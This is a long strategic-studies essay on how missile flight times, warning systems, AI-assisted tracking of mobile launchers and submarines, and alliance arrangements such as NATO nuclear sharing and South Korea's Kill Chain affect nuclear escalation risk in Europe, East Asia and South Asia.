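A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, according to Lewis's *Night of Murder*, an essay on the India-Pakistan crisis of February 2019. A submarine near the American coast could cut this to about ten minutes by firing on a low trajectory. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) uses a flight time of 14 minutes for an American submarine missile fired at China from 4,000 kilometres away. Lewis puts the flight from Pakistan to New Delhi at about seven minutes and from India to Islamabad at under six. *Early Warning in South Asia* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2003) calculates flight times between the two countries as short as five minutes.

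Leaders cannot use all of this time, because detection, assessment and communication take up part of it. Scientific American reports that a radar of the kind India bought from Israel could detect a missile and determine its course within 110 seconds of launch. For every region, the table includes this figure, rounded up to two minutes, and illustrative figures of three minutes for assessment and five for communication and launch.

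| Attack | Flight time | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Russian land-based missile on the United States | About 30 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| US submarine missile on China | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Submarine missile on the United States, low path | About 10 minutes | None |
| Pakistani missile on New Delhi | About 7 minutes | None; 3 minutes short |
| Indian missile on Islamabad | Under 6 minutes | None; over 4 minutes short |

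Even 20 minutes is optimistic, because a leader who waits for both satellite and radar detection loses much of that time. A ground radar cannot detect a long-range missile until it rises above the horizon, many minutes after a satellite has detected the launch. European capitals would have less time than Washington if Russia used shorter-range missiles, because a ballistic missile's flight time depends mainly on distance. A missile fired a few hundred kilometres into NATO territory would arrive about as quickly as an Indian missile fired at Islamabad.

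AI can give leaders more time to decide by speeding up the assessment of a warning, but it cannot lengthen a missile's flight. If software cut assessment from three minutes to one, the American president would have 22 minutes to decide instead of 20, and Chinese leaders would have six instead of four. Indian and Pakistani leaders would still have none. Faster analysis therefore makes the largest relative difference in East Asia, where a few minutes could decide whether China can respond before impact.

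Responding faster can also leave less time to check whether a warning is real. Scientific American mentions an American false alarm that took eight minutes to resolve, longer than a missile's flight to New Delhi or Islamabad. Geese and air turbulence have caused false radar readings. Some non-ballistic missiles leave even less time in South Asia. According to *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, India's supersonic BrahMos cruise missile can reach Pakistani territory in two to five minutes, while Pakistan's slower cruise missiles need ten to fifteen to reach India.

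### Who could launch on warning

Launch on warning is meant to get missiles out of their silos before an attack hits. SIPRI attributes this posture to Russia and the United States, and says that France has neither the policy nor the capability. The posture allows a leader to launch on warning but does not require it. An American or Russian president could still wait for the first explosions and retaliate with submarines, but would probably lose many of the missiles in silos.

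China could not launch on warning when Li wrote. He assumed that China would have no effective warning system for the next ten to fifteen years, and he cited a Chinese exercise in which a crew began preparing a missile at 9:58 and launched it at 10:25. A force that needs 27 minutes to launch cannot escape an attack that arrives in 14. The period Li considered has now ended, and China is adding warning satellites and radars. A crew could also launch much sooner if the missile were in a silo with its warhead already attached.

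Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, argued that American weapons could push China either to enlarge its force or to adopt launch on warning. China has since enlarged its force. The evidence that it has adopted launch on warning is indirect, mainly the new silos, the warning network and American reports of missile drills. Cunningham and Fravel class launch on warning as a first-use posture, because the state fires before any enemy warhead has exploded. Chinese officials could reply that the enemy had already begun a nuclear attack, but if China launched on a false alarm, it would be the first to use nuclear weapons.

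India and Pakistan have too little time to launch on warning, and neither is known to have warning satellites. Mian and colleagues found that radars or infrared satellites would at best give enough warning to confirm that an attack was real. Leaders would have no time to deliberate, so any launch before impact would have to be automatic. They concluded that such an automatic posture would carry a significant likelihood of accidental nuclear war. Lewis thinks it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile landed.

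The lack of warning makes a launch on a false alarm unlikely, but a government that fears an attack must choose between firing before it has any warning and waiting to be hit. In *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), Clary and Narang found that India was becoming able to fire quickly. Former officers of its nuclear command told them that some missiles were at very high readiness even in peacetime. This conflicts with SIPRI's description of India as typically storing warheads apart from launchers. If Clary and Narang are right, the extra readiness would help India strike first or retaliate soon after an attack, but not launch on warning.

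### How an attacker finds a launcher

Hiding nuclear forces matters most for states that cannot rely on warning of an attack. To find a mobile launcher, an attacker needs frequent images, a way to pick out the launcher in them, and other sensors to follow it between images. India's access to satellite images improved quickly, according to Clary and Narang. In 2003 its satellites had a resolution of about 6 metres, which was almost useless against vehicles. By 2018 it had at least six satellites with a resolution of 1 metre or better, enough to tell one type of missile from another. The company Planet was by then offering daily images at 3 to 5 metres from about 150 small satellites.

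Human analysts could not examine daily pictures of an entire country, so automatic recognition becomes more useful as the number of images grows. Software can flag vehicles of the right size and shape, compare a base with its appearance the day before, and direct a drone or a higher-resolution satellite to look again. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Clary and Narang suggest that a single Indian drone could circle above a suspected storage site, detect any vehicle leaving it by radar, and take a detailed radar image while the vehicle was moving.

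Following the vehicle is harder than spotting it. Li describes the method planned for Discoverer II, an American radar satellite project that Congress ended in 2000. When a vehicle passed a road junction, the software would predict a track along every road leading out of it, then use a new radar return to identify the right one. If the vehicle vanished, the system would record its last position as a hiding place. Better software can combine more kinds of evidence to choose between tracks, but each gap in coverage adds junctions and possible hiding places.

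### The basic calculation

Suppose an attacker sees a launcher once and then loses it. The launcher moves at speed v, and a time t passes between the last sighting and the arrival of the attacker's warheads. It could then be anywhere in a circle of radius vt. If each warhead destroys a launcher within a distance R, the number needed to cover the circle is roughly:

warheads needed = (v × t ÷ R)²

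With an illustrative launcher speed v of 40 km/h and a lethal radius R of 3 km per warhead, an attacker needs about five warheads ten minutes after last seeing the launcher and about 178 after an hour. The time t includes the missile's flight, so even an attacker who watches the launcher until firing has to target the area it could reach before the missile arrives.

| Last sighting | Time until impact | Warheads per launcher |
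|---|---|---|
| At launch of an Indian missile at Pakistan | 6 minutes | 2 |
| At launch of a US submarine missile at China | 14 minutes | 10 |
| At launch of a missile from another continent | 30 minutes | 44 |
| An hour before impact | 60 minutes | 178 |

AI helps the attacker mainly by shortening t, the delay between seeing a launcher and striking it. Halving t cuts the number of warheads needed to a quarter, so a state gains more by reducing the delay than by buying more warheads. A launcher crew could cancel this gain by driving twice as fast, if road conditions allowed. Pakistan is at a disadvantage because Indian missiles arrive so soon that its launchers would have little time to move.

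The formula leaves out several things that change the answer. Warheads destroy circular areas, which must overlap to avoid leaving gaps, and in Li's version this raises the number of warheads needed by more than half. Launchers' dependence on roads lowers the number, because an attacker can ignore ground where a heavy launcher cannot drive. A convincing decoy for every launcher would double it. A tunnel may protect a launcher from blast and conceal whether it is inside. Cloud blocks ordinary cameras, so crews can move in bad weather and t keeps growing until another sensor finds them.

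Misidentification can be worse than any of these. In a country with 100 launchers and a million lorries, software that recognised 95 per cent of the launchers and mistook only one lorry in a thousand for a launcher would flag 95 launchers and 1,000 lorries. An attacker would have to check or strike all 1,095 vehicles and would still miss five launchers.

If a conventional weapon destroyed everything within 30 metres, and a nuclear weapon everything within 3 kilometres, an attacker would need 10,000 times as many conventional weapons to cover the same area. Conventional forces therefore cannot bombard the whole search area and have to track the launcher until the weapon hits it. A drone that can search and strike on the same flight avoids much of the delay between finding the launcher and hitting it, if the drone survives over enemy territory.

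### What the published models found

Li applied a similar calculation to the DF-31, a Chinese road-mobile missile. He assumed that China had 20 launchers, that the United States knew where all of them were when it fired, and that each 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher within 2.875 kilometres. If the launchers moved at 40 km/h, the attacker needed eight warheads per launcher on China's average road network and 16 where roads were dense. Even at 90 km/h on dense roads, which Li considered technically challenging for such vehicles, it needed 80 per launcher. That required 1,600 warheads, and the United States then had 1,632 of that type on submarines. Li concluded that moving the launchers would not save them if the attacker had already found them.

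His result depended on China's force being small at the time. If the United States now aimed two warheads at each of China's new silos, it would have about 730 left on its missiles, enough to cover some 45 launchers at 16 warheads each. It could add warheads from storage, but that would take time and China might notice. China's empty silos therefore help protect its mobile missiles, because an attacker would use warheads on the silos that it could otherwise use against the mobile missiles.

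Silos have become easier to destroy for reasons that have little to do with AI. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (International Security, 2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press summarise models of attacks on hardened targets. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today, because missiles have become much more accurate. If one warhead were fired at each of 200 silos, about 182 would have survived in 1985 and about 20 would survive now. A second warhead for each silo would reduce the 20 to about two, if the warheads failed independently.

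Lieber and Press are less specific about hidden forces. They note that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, and that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing. They conclude that a state can no longer take concealment for granted. This conclusion is a judgement about a trend, so it carries less weight than the silo estimate, which is based on known relationships between accuracy, explosive yield and silo hardness.

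In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test whether China's force as a whole could have retaliated after a Soviet first strike in 1984 or an American one in 2000 or 2010. Retaliation was "far from assured" in every case. Wu infers that China's standard for effective deterrence was very low, and that its leaders put political control of the weapons ahead of making them survivable. In an earlier talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Wu (2019) thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity.

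The two findings are consistent, but the second is less reassuring than it seems because retaliation was already uncertain in 2010. They also complicate the usual theory that deterrence requires a secure second strike. If Chinese leaders accepted uncertain retaliation for decades, a modest improvement in American tracking would not necessarily have alarmed them. Their later build-up suggests that they have become less willing to accept that uncertainty.

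Clary and Narang assess India's options and capabilities but do not run a full simulation. They consider an Indian strike that destroys 90 per cent of Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons and leaves perhaps five missiles, which should normally deter any reasonable Indian leader. India might be tempted to attack anyway if it believed that its missile defences could stop those five. But if each interception had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of stopping all five would be only 59 per cent. India's defence research agency has claimed a success rate of 99.8 per cent for its planned system, a figure that Clary and Narang do not believe.

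Calculations of whether Pakistan's longer-range force would survive an attack give India only a "modest chance" of eliminating it, even after large investments in missiles and surveillance. Pakistan has dug storage sites into mountains, and each could hold dozens of launchers or none. India might have to aim several warheads at the entrances to an empty site. But Pakistan probably keeps some weapons together at the start of a crisis, when India would have the best chance of destroying them. If either government expected the other to exploit such an opportunity, both would have reasons to fire early.

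Many Indian analysts reject the claim about India's intentions. *India and Counterforce* (2020), published by the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, argues that the evidence is unconvincing because it consists of statements by mostly retired officials and separate pieces of technology. This objection does not affect the calculation of what India could do. India could use satellites and accurate missiles in a first strike whatever it bought them for, and Pakistani planners cannot safely assume that it never will.

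### Submarines

The same formula gives far larger numbers at sea. A submarine travelling at 10 km/h for a day could be anywhere within 240 kilometres of its last known position. Assuming for illustration that a nuclear weapon could destroy it from 5 kilometres away, an attacker would need about 2,300 weapons to cover the area. Attackers therefore try to follow each submarine continuously or destroy it in port. AI can help separate the sound of a submarine from other noise, but it cannot recover a sound too faint for any sensor to pick up.

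According to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the cold war, long before modern machine learning. Longer-range missiles let the Soviet Union, and later Russia, keep these submarines close to home in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, where ships, aircraft and attack submarines guard them. This gives an attacker a smaller area to search, but the attacker must first get sensors past the guards. Cheap uncrewed vehicles could make this easier, and a damaged or captured one might cause an incident even if it never found a submarine.

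China bases its missile submarines on Hainan island, in the South China Sea. They can reach the open Pacific only through straits that the United States and its allies can watch. Longer-range missiles reduce the need for that journey, as they did for Russia, but China has had less time than Russia to develop quiet submarines and build up patrol experience. AI-assisted sonar could matter more against China's submarines than against Russia's, because there are fewer of them and they have fewer routes to the open ocean. Navies rarely disclose how often they find each other's submarines, so outsiders have little evidence to test this.

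India's sea-based force is too small to rely on yet. Clary and Narang write that its first missile submarine, the Arihant, entered service in 2016, needed large-scale repairs after an accident in 2017, and made its first announced deterrent patrol in 2018. A navy usually needs at least three or four such submarines to keep one at sea at all times, because the others are being repaired, training, or travelling to or from patrol. India's submarines are therefore more exposed to an attack on their ports than to any new method of detecting them at sea.

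Pakistan has chosen to put nuclear-capable cruise missiles on conventionally powered submarines. It tested the Babur-3, with an announced range of 450 kilometres, in January 2017. According to *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, the first of its new Hangor-class submarines entered service in April 2026, and the class should become fully operational in 2026 or 2027. The submarine's entry into service does not prove that it carries nuclear weapons. Because of the Babur-3's range, a submarine armed with it would also have to patrol fairly close to India, where Indian ships and aircraft could concentrate their search. Clary and Narang also warn of an accident or unauthorised launch if Pakistan's navy has to manage nuclear weapons before it is ready.

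### Whether hiding keeps pace with finding

Simple countermeasures could help mobile launchers evade radar satellites. Li considered a proposed American system of 21 satellites, each of which could watch a given point for about 13 minutes before the next took over. A launcher driving 3 metres from a row of three-storey buildings would be visible less than a quarter of the time. On a road lined with trees, it would almost never be visible. It could also avoid being tracked by stopping, because the tracking radar detects only moving objects. China would know roughly when satellites were due and could choose which side of the road to hide on.

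*Hide and Seek* (2021), MacDonald's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar result with more detailed simulations, which covered satellite constellations, the uncertainty in a launcher's position, and attacks on both equal and weaker opponents. The attacker needed 50 or more radar satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars, and the defender could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available. MacDonald therefore thought radar satellites were unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles.

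*The end of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduces a set of articles on small satellites, machine learning, cyber weapons and quantum technology. MAD is mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. The articles cover mobile missiles, submarines, nuclear command and missile defence, and Glaser concludes overall that American prospects for limiting the damage from retaliation are "poor and declining". SIPRI cites this article in making a similar judgement about advanced nuclear states, so its judgement should not count as separate confirmation.

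Hidden forces have an advantage partly because an attacker has to find nearly every weapon at about the same time, while the defender may need only a few to survive. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 50 would be about 8 per cent. At 99 per cent per launcher, it would be about 61 per cent.

Lieber and Press, however, stress that attackers can combine sensors. Trees block a satellite's radar, but a spy, an intercepted radio message or a sensor hidden beside the road can still reveal a launcher. Private companies are also paying for many satellites that armed forces can use, so an attacker need not pay the full cost MacDonald calculated. The chance of losing every launcher also rises sharply if all the crews use the same kind of camouflage and software learns to recognise it, because the launchers'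 chances of survival are then no longer independent.

Hiding still seems likely to work for a large country with varied forces, because an attacker would have to defeat several kinds of concealment at once. It is less likely to work for a small force with few roads and predictable bases, especially if enemy drones can stay overhead.

### How far AI threatens the second strike in each region

In the Euro-Atlantic, AI is unlikely to let either side disarm the other in the near future. Russia and the United States each have large forces on land and at sea, and Britain and France can retaliate from submarines. Launch on warning is the greater danger, because Russian and American leaders have enough time to act on an alarm but perhaps not enough to be sure it is real.

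China's second strike is more secure than it was in 2010, mainly because China has more weapons and more targets for an attacker to hit. Better American tracking could still reduce the number of mobile missiles that survive, and Chinese planners cannot measure that reduction before a war. They also have so few minutes to launch on warning that faster software would be tempting. North Korea is more exposed because its arsenal and territory are small and American and South Korean aircraft could operate close to its launchers, though mountains and tunnels would help hide the launchers. None of the models described here covers North Korea.

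The threat is more serious in South Asia, mainly for Pakistan. India has better sensors than it had in 2003, and its missiles arrive before a launcher can move far. Yet Clary and Narang's estimate suggests that Pakistan could expect some of its weapons to survive, particularly if it dispersed them early. Dispersal would make the weapons harder to destroy but also harder to control, and India might mistake it for preparation to fire. Pakistan's sensors pose little threat to India's own force. That force is more vulnerable to China, which has many more warheads and satellites, although India can disperse its launchers over a much larger territory than Pakistan can.

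## Alliance records and the control of escalation

A crisis in Europe or East Asia would involve allies as well as the two opponents considered in calculations of flight times and search areas. Some allies provide airfields, radars and targeting data for American forces, and some could start a war that they would need the United States to finish. Treaties and the records of joint committees show what these governments have promised each other and who controls the nuclear weapons.

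### Three kinds of commitment

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, NATO members agree that an armed attack on one is an attack on all. Each member then takes "such action as it deems necessary", so the treaty obliges nobody to use nuclear weapons, or even to send troops. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which dates from 1966, handles nuclear policy, covering doctrine, planning, forces and exercises (NATO, *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*). Every ally except France is a member (Reuters, *NATO says it agrees to modernise nuclear capabilities*, 2026). In June 2026 the group issued its first public statement in 19 years (LRT, *NATO breaks 19-year silence on nuclear deterrence*, 2026). In it, ministers agreed to modernise the alliance's nuclear forces and strengthen its planning.

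The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States keeps 100 to 120 B61 nuclear bombs at six or seven European bases. William Alberque, a former NATO official, writes that Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands fly their own aircraft for the nuclear mission. Turkey still stores bombs but left the mission in 1995, and Britain is rejoining it with 12 F-35A fighters. NATO says the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of the bombs, so a Belgian pilot could drop one only after the American president released it.

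In East Asia, the United States has separate treaties with Japan, South Korea and other allies. In its 1953 treaty with South Korea and its 1960 treaty with Japan, each side undertakes to "act to meet the common danger" under its own constitution. Neither treaty obliges Japan and South Korea to defend each other. The United States withdrew its last nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991 and shares none with its Asian allies. Taiwan has had no defence treaty with Washington since 1980, so there is the least formal consultation over the dispute most likely to cause a war with China.

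South Korea has the most developed arrangement in the region. It launched the Nuclear Consultative Group (NCG) with the United States in Seoul on 18 July 2023, according to The White House's *Joint Readout of the Inaugural U.S.-ROK Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2023). The U.S. Department of War's *Joint Press Statement on the Sixth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2026) lists the group's work, including consultation in a nuclear crisis, exercises and "conventional-nuclear integration", which means that South Korean conventional forces would support American nuclear missions, as The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US reaffirm goal of NK denuclearization* explains. At the June 2026 meeting, the two governments signed rules for protecting the secrets they exchange.

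| | NATO | US alliances in East Asia | India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence promise | Collective | A separate treaty for each ally | None from a nuclear-armed state |
| Nuclear weapons | American, British and French; US bombs at European bases | American only, with none based in Japan or South Korea | Their own |
| Nuclear consultation | A planning group of 31 members | A group with South Korea and a dialogue with Japan | None with outside powers |
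| Outside restraint | US control of the shared bombs | US intelligence, wartime command and nuclear weapons | Diplomatic mediation |

### Shared software and shared mistakes

If several allies rely on the same software, one fault can mislead all of them. In March 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System for its operational headquarters from the American company Palantir. NCIA, the NATO agency that handled the purchase, says in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) that officers can use the system's language models and other machine learning to combine intelligence reports, find targets, plan operations and decide faster. The purchase took six months, one of the quickest in NATO's history. American commands around the world already used Maven heavily, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning* (2025), so many European and American officers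 now work with versions of the same product.

Use of Maven is spreading. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, which directs the alliance's largest exercises, was training staff on the system by August 2025, as it reports in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). Vice Admiral Morley, quoted by Janes, said of Maven, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." None of these accounts mentions a nuclear role for Maven. But if officers use it to find targets in Russia, some of those targets could be Iskander launchers, which may carry nuclear warheads.

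Agreement between allies is weaker evidence if their software shares errors, as with warning sensors trained on the same data. Suppose analysts in three capitals each wrongly believe one in ten false reports that Russia is loading nuclear warheads. If their mistakes are independent, all three teams will believe about one false report in 1,000. If shared software causes half of each team's mistakes, all three will believe about 50 in 1,000.

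Sharing data can also help allies catch mistakes if each contributes a different sensor. The United States, Japan and South Korea have exchanged data on North Korean missile launches in real time since December 2023. Japanese and South Korean radars observe the same missile from different places, so analysts can check one against the other. They can't do this if they see only a combined picture assembled by software.

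The same problem could arise between China and Russia. President Putin said in October 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system, but neither government has published details. If the two systems used similar algorithms, the same unusual sunlight or rocket test could trigger false alarms in both, and each government might take the other's alarm as confirmation.

Pakistan depends on Chinese equipment but has no Chinese promise to defend it. China supplied 81 per cent of Pakistan's arms imports in 2020–24, according to SIPRI. Pakistani officials have described a locally made data link, Data Link 17, that connects Chinese weapons with other equipment, including a Swedish-made radar aircraft. A fighter can use target data from that aircraft and keep its own radar off, which makes the fighter harder to detect. The pilot then depends on the distant sensor and its software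 to identify the target.

China may also have supplied Pakistan with intelligence during the fighting in May 2025. That July, India's deputy army chief, Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, said Pakistan had received live information from China about Indian positions. Pakistan's army chief denied receiving outside support, and India has not published its evidence. If the claim is true, a mistake in Chinese image analysis could reach Pakistani commanders within minutes, and China would have no formal say in how they acted on it. India would also have to decide whether to jam a Chinese satellite and risk a confrontation with a second nuclear-armed state.

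India's military suppliers include Russia, France and the United States. A 2020 agreement gives India access to American geospatial data, which can help it aim missiles. Because its equipment comes from several countries, a fault in one supplier's software is less likely to affect all of it, but Indian engineers have more trouble connecting the different systems.

### South Korea's plan to strike first

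An ally can also start a conflict that its guarantor then has to fight. South Korea plans to destroy North Korean missiles on the ground if it detects signs of an imminent nuclear attack. This plan, known as Kill Chain, is the first part of South Korea's three-axis system. The second is missile defence, and the third is retaliatory strikes on North Korea's leaders and military facilities, as CFR's *South Korea's Revitalized Three-Axis System* explains. Kill Chain's targets include launch sites, mobile launchers and command systems, according to Naval News' *South Korea's Hyunmoo-V Ballistic Missile and Joint Strike Ship*.

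In *Defense Innovation 4.0*, a programme of the Yoon Suk Yeol government, South Korea's Ministry of National Defense promised an "AI-based decision and unmanned strike system" for the three axes. A ministry official also told The Korea Times (2023) about a "Kill Web" that would use cyber operations and electronic warfare to stop a missile before launch. These announcements do not show how much of the software works. President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025, has kept the three axes. His government plans to spend about 6.9 trillion won on them, according to the news agency Newspim (2026).

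South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so it would depend on the United States if Kill Chain only partly succeeded. If it destroyed 90 per cent of North Korea's roughly 60 warheads, six would remain. If North Korea fired all six and missile defences had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all would be 26 per cent. The American president would then probably face a nuclear explosion in South Korea, in a war in which Seoul had ordered the first strike.

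*Navigating South Korea's Plan for Preemption* (Work, 2023) describes American officials' fear that South Korea's Strategic Command, which opened in October 2024 to run the three axes, could provoke the nuclear escalation it is supposed to deter. Some South Koreans wanted to keep the Strategic Command outside the combined command led by an American general, so that Washington could not stop a strike. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the two presidents agreed to connect the commands closely. This gave South Korea more say in nuclear planning and the United States a better chance of restraining South Korea.

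Researchers also note that South Korea depends on American intelligence to use these weapons effectively. This gives the United States a practical way to slow a pre-emptive strike, since it controls some of the information needed to aim one. South Korea is reducing that dependence by buying its own satellites and reconnaissance drones. It also aims to take over wartime command by 2029, when a South Korean general would lead both countries' troops on the peninsula, according to Defense News' *South Korea supercharges defense budget to record levels* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Defense budget for 2027 at record 72.6 trillion won* (2026) reports that parliament raised spending on this transfer and on self-reliance by 32.1 per cent for 2027, to 11.9 trillion won. Better South Korean AI could therefore make the country's targeting more accurate and also weaken the United States' ability to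 slow a strike.

South Korea's Kill Chain plan and North Korea's nuclear law both provide for striking first if the other side seems about to attack. Work cites the analyst Ankit Panda's warning that Kim Jong Un might delegate nuclear authority in a crisis so that his weapons could still be used if he died. Kill Chain may be one reason North Korea's new constitution appears to allow such delegation.

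A South Korean strike could also bring in North Korea's partners. China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961, and Russia signed one in June 2024 that provides for military help if either side suffers an armed invasion. Ukrainian military intelligence said in August 2026 that North Korea had begun sending a missile unit with 120 ballistic missiles and six launchers to Russia, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 11, 2026*. If so, North Korean engineers could learn how their missiles perform against modern defences. In March 2025, North Korea unveiled an airborne warning aircraft, which South Korea's military suspected contained Russian parts, and Kim watched tests of drones that state media said used AI.

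### Consultation and the pace of war

AI shortens the time between finding a target and attacking it, which leaves allies less time to consult. The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses calls the American campaign against Iran in 2026 the first in which AI coordinated every stage of the attack process within seconds or minutes. It says that American forces disabled about 1,000 sites in the first 24 hours. At that rate, they would have disabled about 80 more during a two-hour meeting of allies. The institute also reports that accepting some errors in the AI systems contributed to civilian harm.

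In a war with Russia or North Korea, some of those sites could hold nuclear weapons or the communication links used to control them. Allied governments can reduce this danger by agreeing before a war which targets commanders may not strike without higher approval. Once fighting starts, ministers are unlikely to review each target, and a commander using AI can work through an approved list faster than they can reconsider it.

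Nuclear use by NATO would be slower. According to a 2022 NATO fact sheet, a mission with the shared bombs needs the approval of the Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. But the United States has promised since 1962 to consult its allies on nuclear use only "time and circumstances permitting", and it could fire its own submarine missiles without the group's approval. NATO members practised these consultations in February 2026, according to a NATO account of that month's meeting. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Joint Statement on the U.S.-ROK Nuclear Consultative Group Simulation* (2024) records that American and South Korean officials held their first NCG simulation in September 2024.

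An opponent may mistake a nuclear exercise for preparation for war. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed nuclear release procedures in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert, though historians dispute how seriously its leaders feared an attack. Software that searches for early signs of war would look for signs that an exercise can also produce, such as unusual message traffic and meetings of nuclear planners. Its operators would need to train it to recognise exercises, but a real consultation in a crisis might look identical.

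### Doubts about Washington and France's offer

When allies doubt that the United States would risk its own cities for them, they have more reason to build forces of their own. In August 2026 President Trump called planned exercises with South Korea "totally inappropriate and hostile" and said he would scale them back, according to Defense News. Infobae's *Seúl y Washington reincorporan la desnuclearización del régimen norcoreano* (2026) reports that the NCG's December 2025 statement had already left out North Korea, prompting speculation that Washington wanted to make talks with Kim easier. The June 2026 statement restored the goal of North Korean nuclear disarmament. The NCG's seventh meeting was due in Washington on 7 and 8 December, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026).

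South Korea has so far invested in conventional missiles, drones and nuclear-powered submarines. President Lee has warned that giving up on North Korean disarmament could lead others in the region, such as Japan, to seek nuclear weapons. Japan decided in 2022 to buy long-range missiles for "counterstrike". Like Kill Chain, these forces could reassure a public that doubts Washington but also give an opponent more reasons to fire early.

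On 2 March 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base, President Macron announced the first increase in French nuclear warheads since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*. He also announced a policy he called "forward deterrence", under which partner countries can join French nuclear exercises and temporarily host aircraft from France's nuclear force. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) lists Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden as possible hosts. AFP's *France to increase nuclear warheads, work with allies to protect Europe* (2026) links the speech to European worry about Washington's commitment.

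Under the offer, France will not share the final decision, the planning or the execution of a nuclear strike, and Macron called a "rigid guarantee" imprudent. The French research institute Ifri (2026) thinks this remark may limit the policy's reach, though allies have not criticised it. According to Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026), one of the policy's aims is to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. A German government that trusts France even a little has less reason to consider acquiring its own nuclear weapons.

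The policy makes French movements harder for Russia to interpret. The Rafale fighter can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, and until now its nuclear squadrons have been based in France. If several flew to Poland in a crisis, Russian analysts would have to decide whether they were there to reassure Poland or to prepare a strike. Software trained on years of images would have few examples of such a visit. Frequent, announced deployments in peacetime would give both the analysts and the software a better baseline for normal activity.

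### Whether alliances add risk or restrain it

The argument that alliances add risk is that they create more ways for a war to start and more governments that can make mistakes. NATO presents its three separate centres of nuclear decision-making, in Washington, London and Paris, as a strength because an attacker must take all of them into account. If an attacker believed that each had an even chance of retaliating, independently of the others, the chance of facing no retaliation would be only one in eight. But more independent decision-makers also create more chances for error. If each capital had a 1 per cent chance of ordering a strike by mistake in a severe crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken strike would be about 3 per cent.

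The case for restraint has historical support. In November 2010 North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong, killing four people. Robert Gates, then US defense secretary, recalled in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that American officials thought South Korea's first plans for retaliation were disproportionately aggressive and spent days persuading Seoul to limit its response. The United States also pressed South Korea to give up a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, and made Taiwan do the same in 1988. Without that pressure, East Asia might now have two more nuclear-armed states.

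Governments form alliances where they already expect danger, so comparing regions cannot settle whether alliances restrain escalation. Without American troops, Korea might have had another war since 1953, or North Korea might have felt less need for nuclear weapons. The way particular arrangements work is better evidence. American control of the bombs in Europe prevents the host countries from using them alone, whatever software those countries buy. In Korea, restraint depends more on Seoul's need for American intelligence and command, which is due to shrink. AI is therefore more likely to weaken alliance restraint in Korea than in Europe. NATO is more exposed to shared errors because so many of its headquarters use the same system.

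### South Asia's partners and mediators

Pakistan has no nuclear guarantor, but some officials have suggested that it may now be Saudi Arabia's. The two countries signed a mutual defence agreement on 17 September 2025. DW reported that Defence Minister Khawaja Asif, asked whether Pakistan's nuclear deterrent would be available to the Saudis, said that "the capabilities we possess, will be made available". He later said that a nuclear umbrella was "not on the radar", according to Chatham House's *Saudi Arabia and Pakistan's mutual defence pact sets a precedent*, and the announcement of the agreement did not mention nuclear weapons. Later that month he avoided the question in another interview, according to Dawn's *Defence minister skirts 'nukes' question* (2025).

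Analysts disagree about these statements. The Arms Control Association's *Pakistan Extends Nuclear Deterrence to Saudi Arabia* takes officials' comments as a sign that the pact includes nuclear deterrence, and RUSI's *The Saudi-Pakistan Nuclear Agreement* goes further, arguing that the two countries made an older secret deal public. Akhtar, in *Beyond the Hype*, denies that the pact is a nuclear umbrella. The published record fits her view better, because NATO and the NCG have committees, exercises and rules for nuclear consultation, and neither Pakistan nor Saudi Arabia has announced anything similar.

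CSIS's *All Military Means?* warns that the ambiguity risks overstretching Pakistan's deterrent and feeding misperceptions. If Pakistan moved long-range missiles during a crisis in the Gulf, Indian satellites would detect launchers leaving their bases, but software that flags such movements could not show New Delhi which country the missiles were meant to deter.

India and Pakistan have relied on outside governments to help end their crises, most recently the United States in May 2025. An outside government can provide independent evidence, for example by using its own satellites to check a report that one side is moving warheads. It can also expose a forged video before either side acts on it. But it must be willing to get involved, and both sides must trust it. India would probably doubt Chinese evidence because China arms Pakistan, and Pakistan has similar reason to doubt American evidence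 because the United States sees India as a partner against China.

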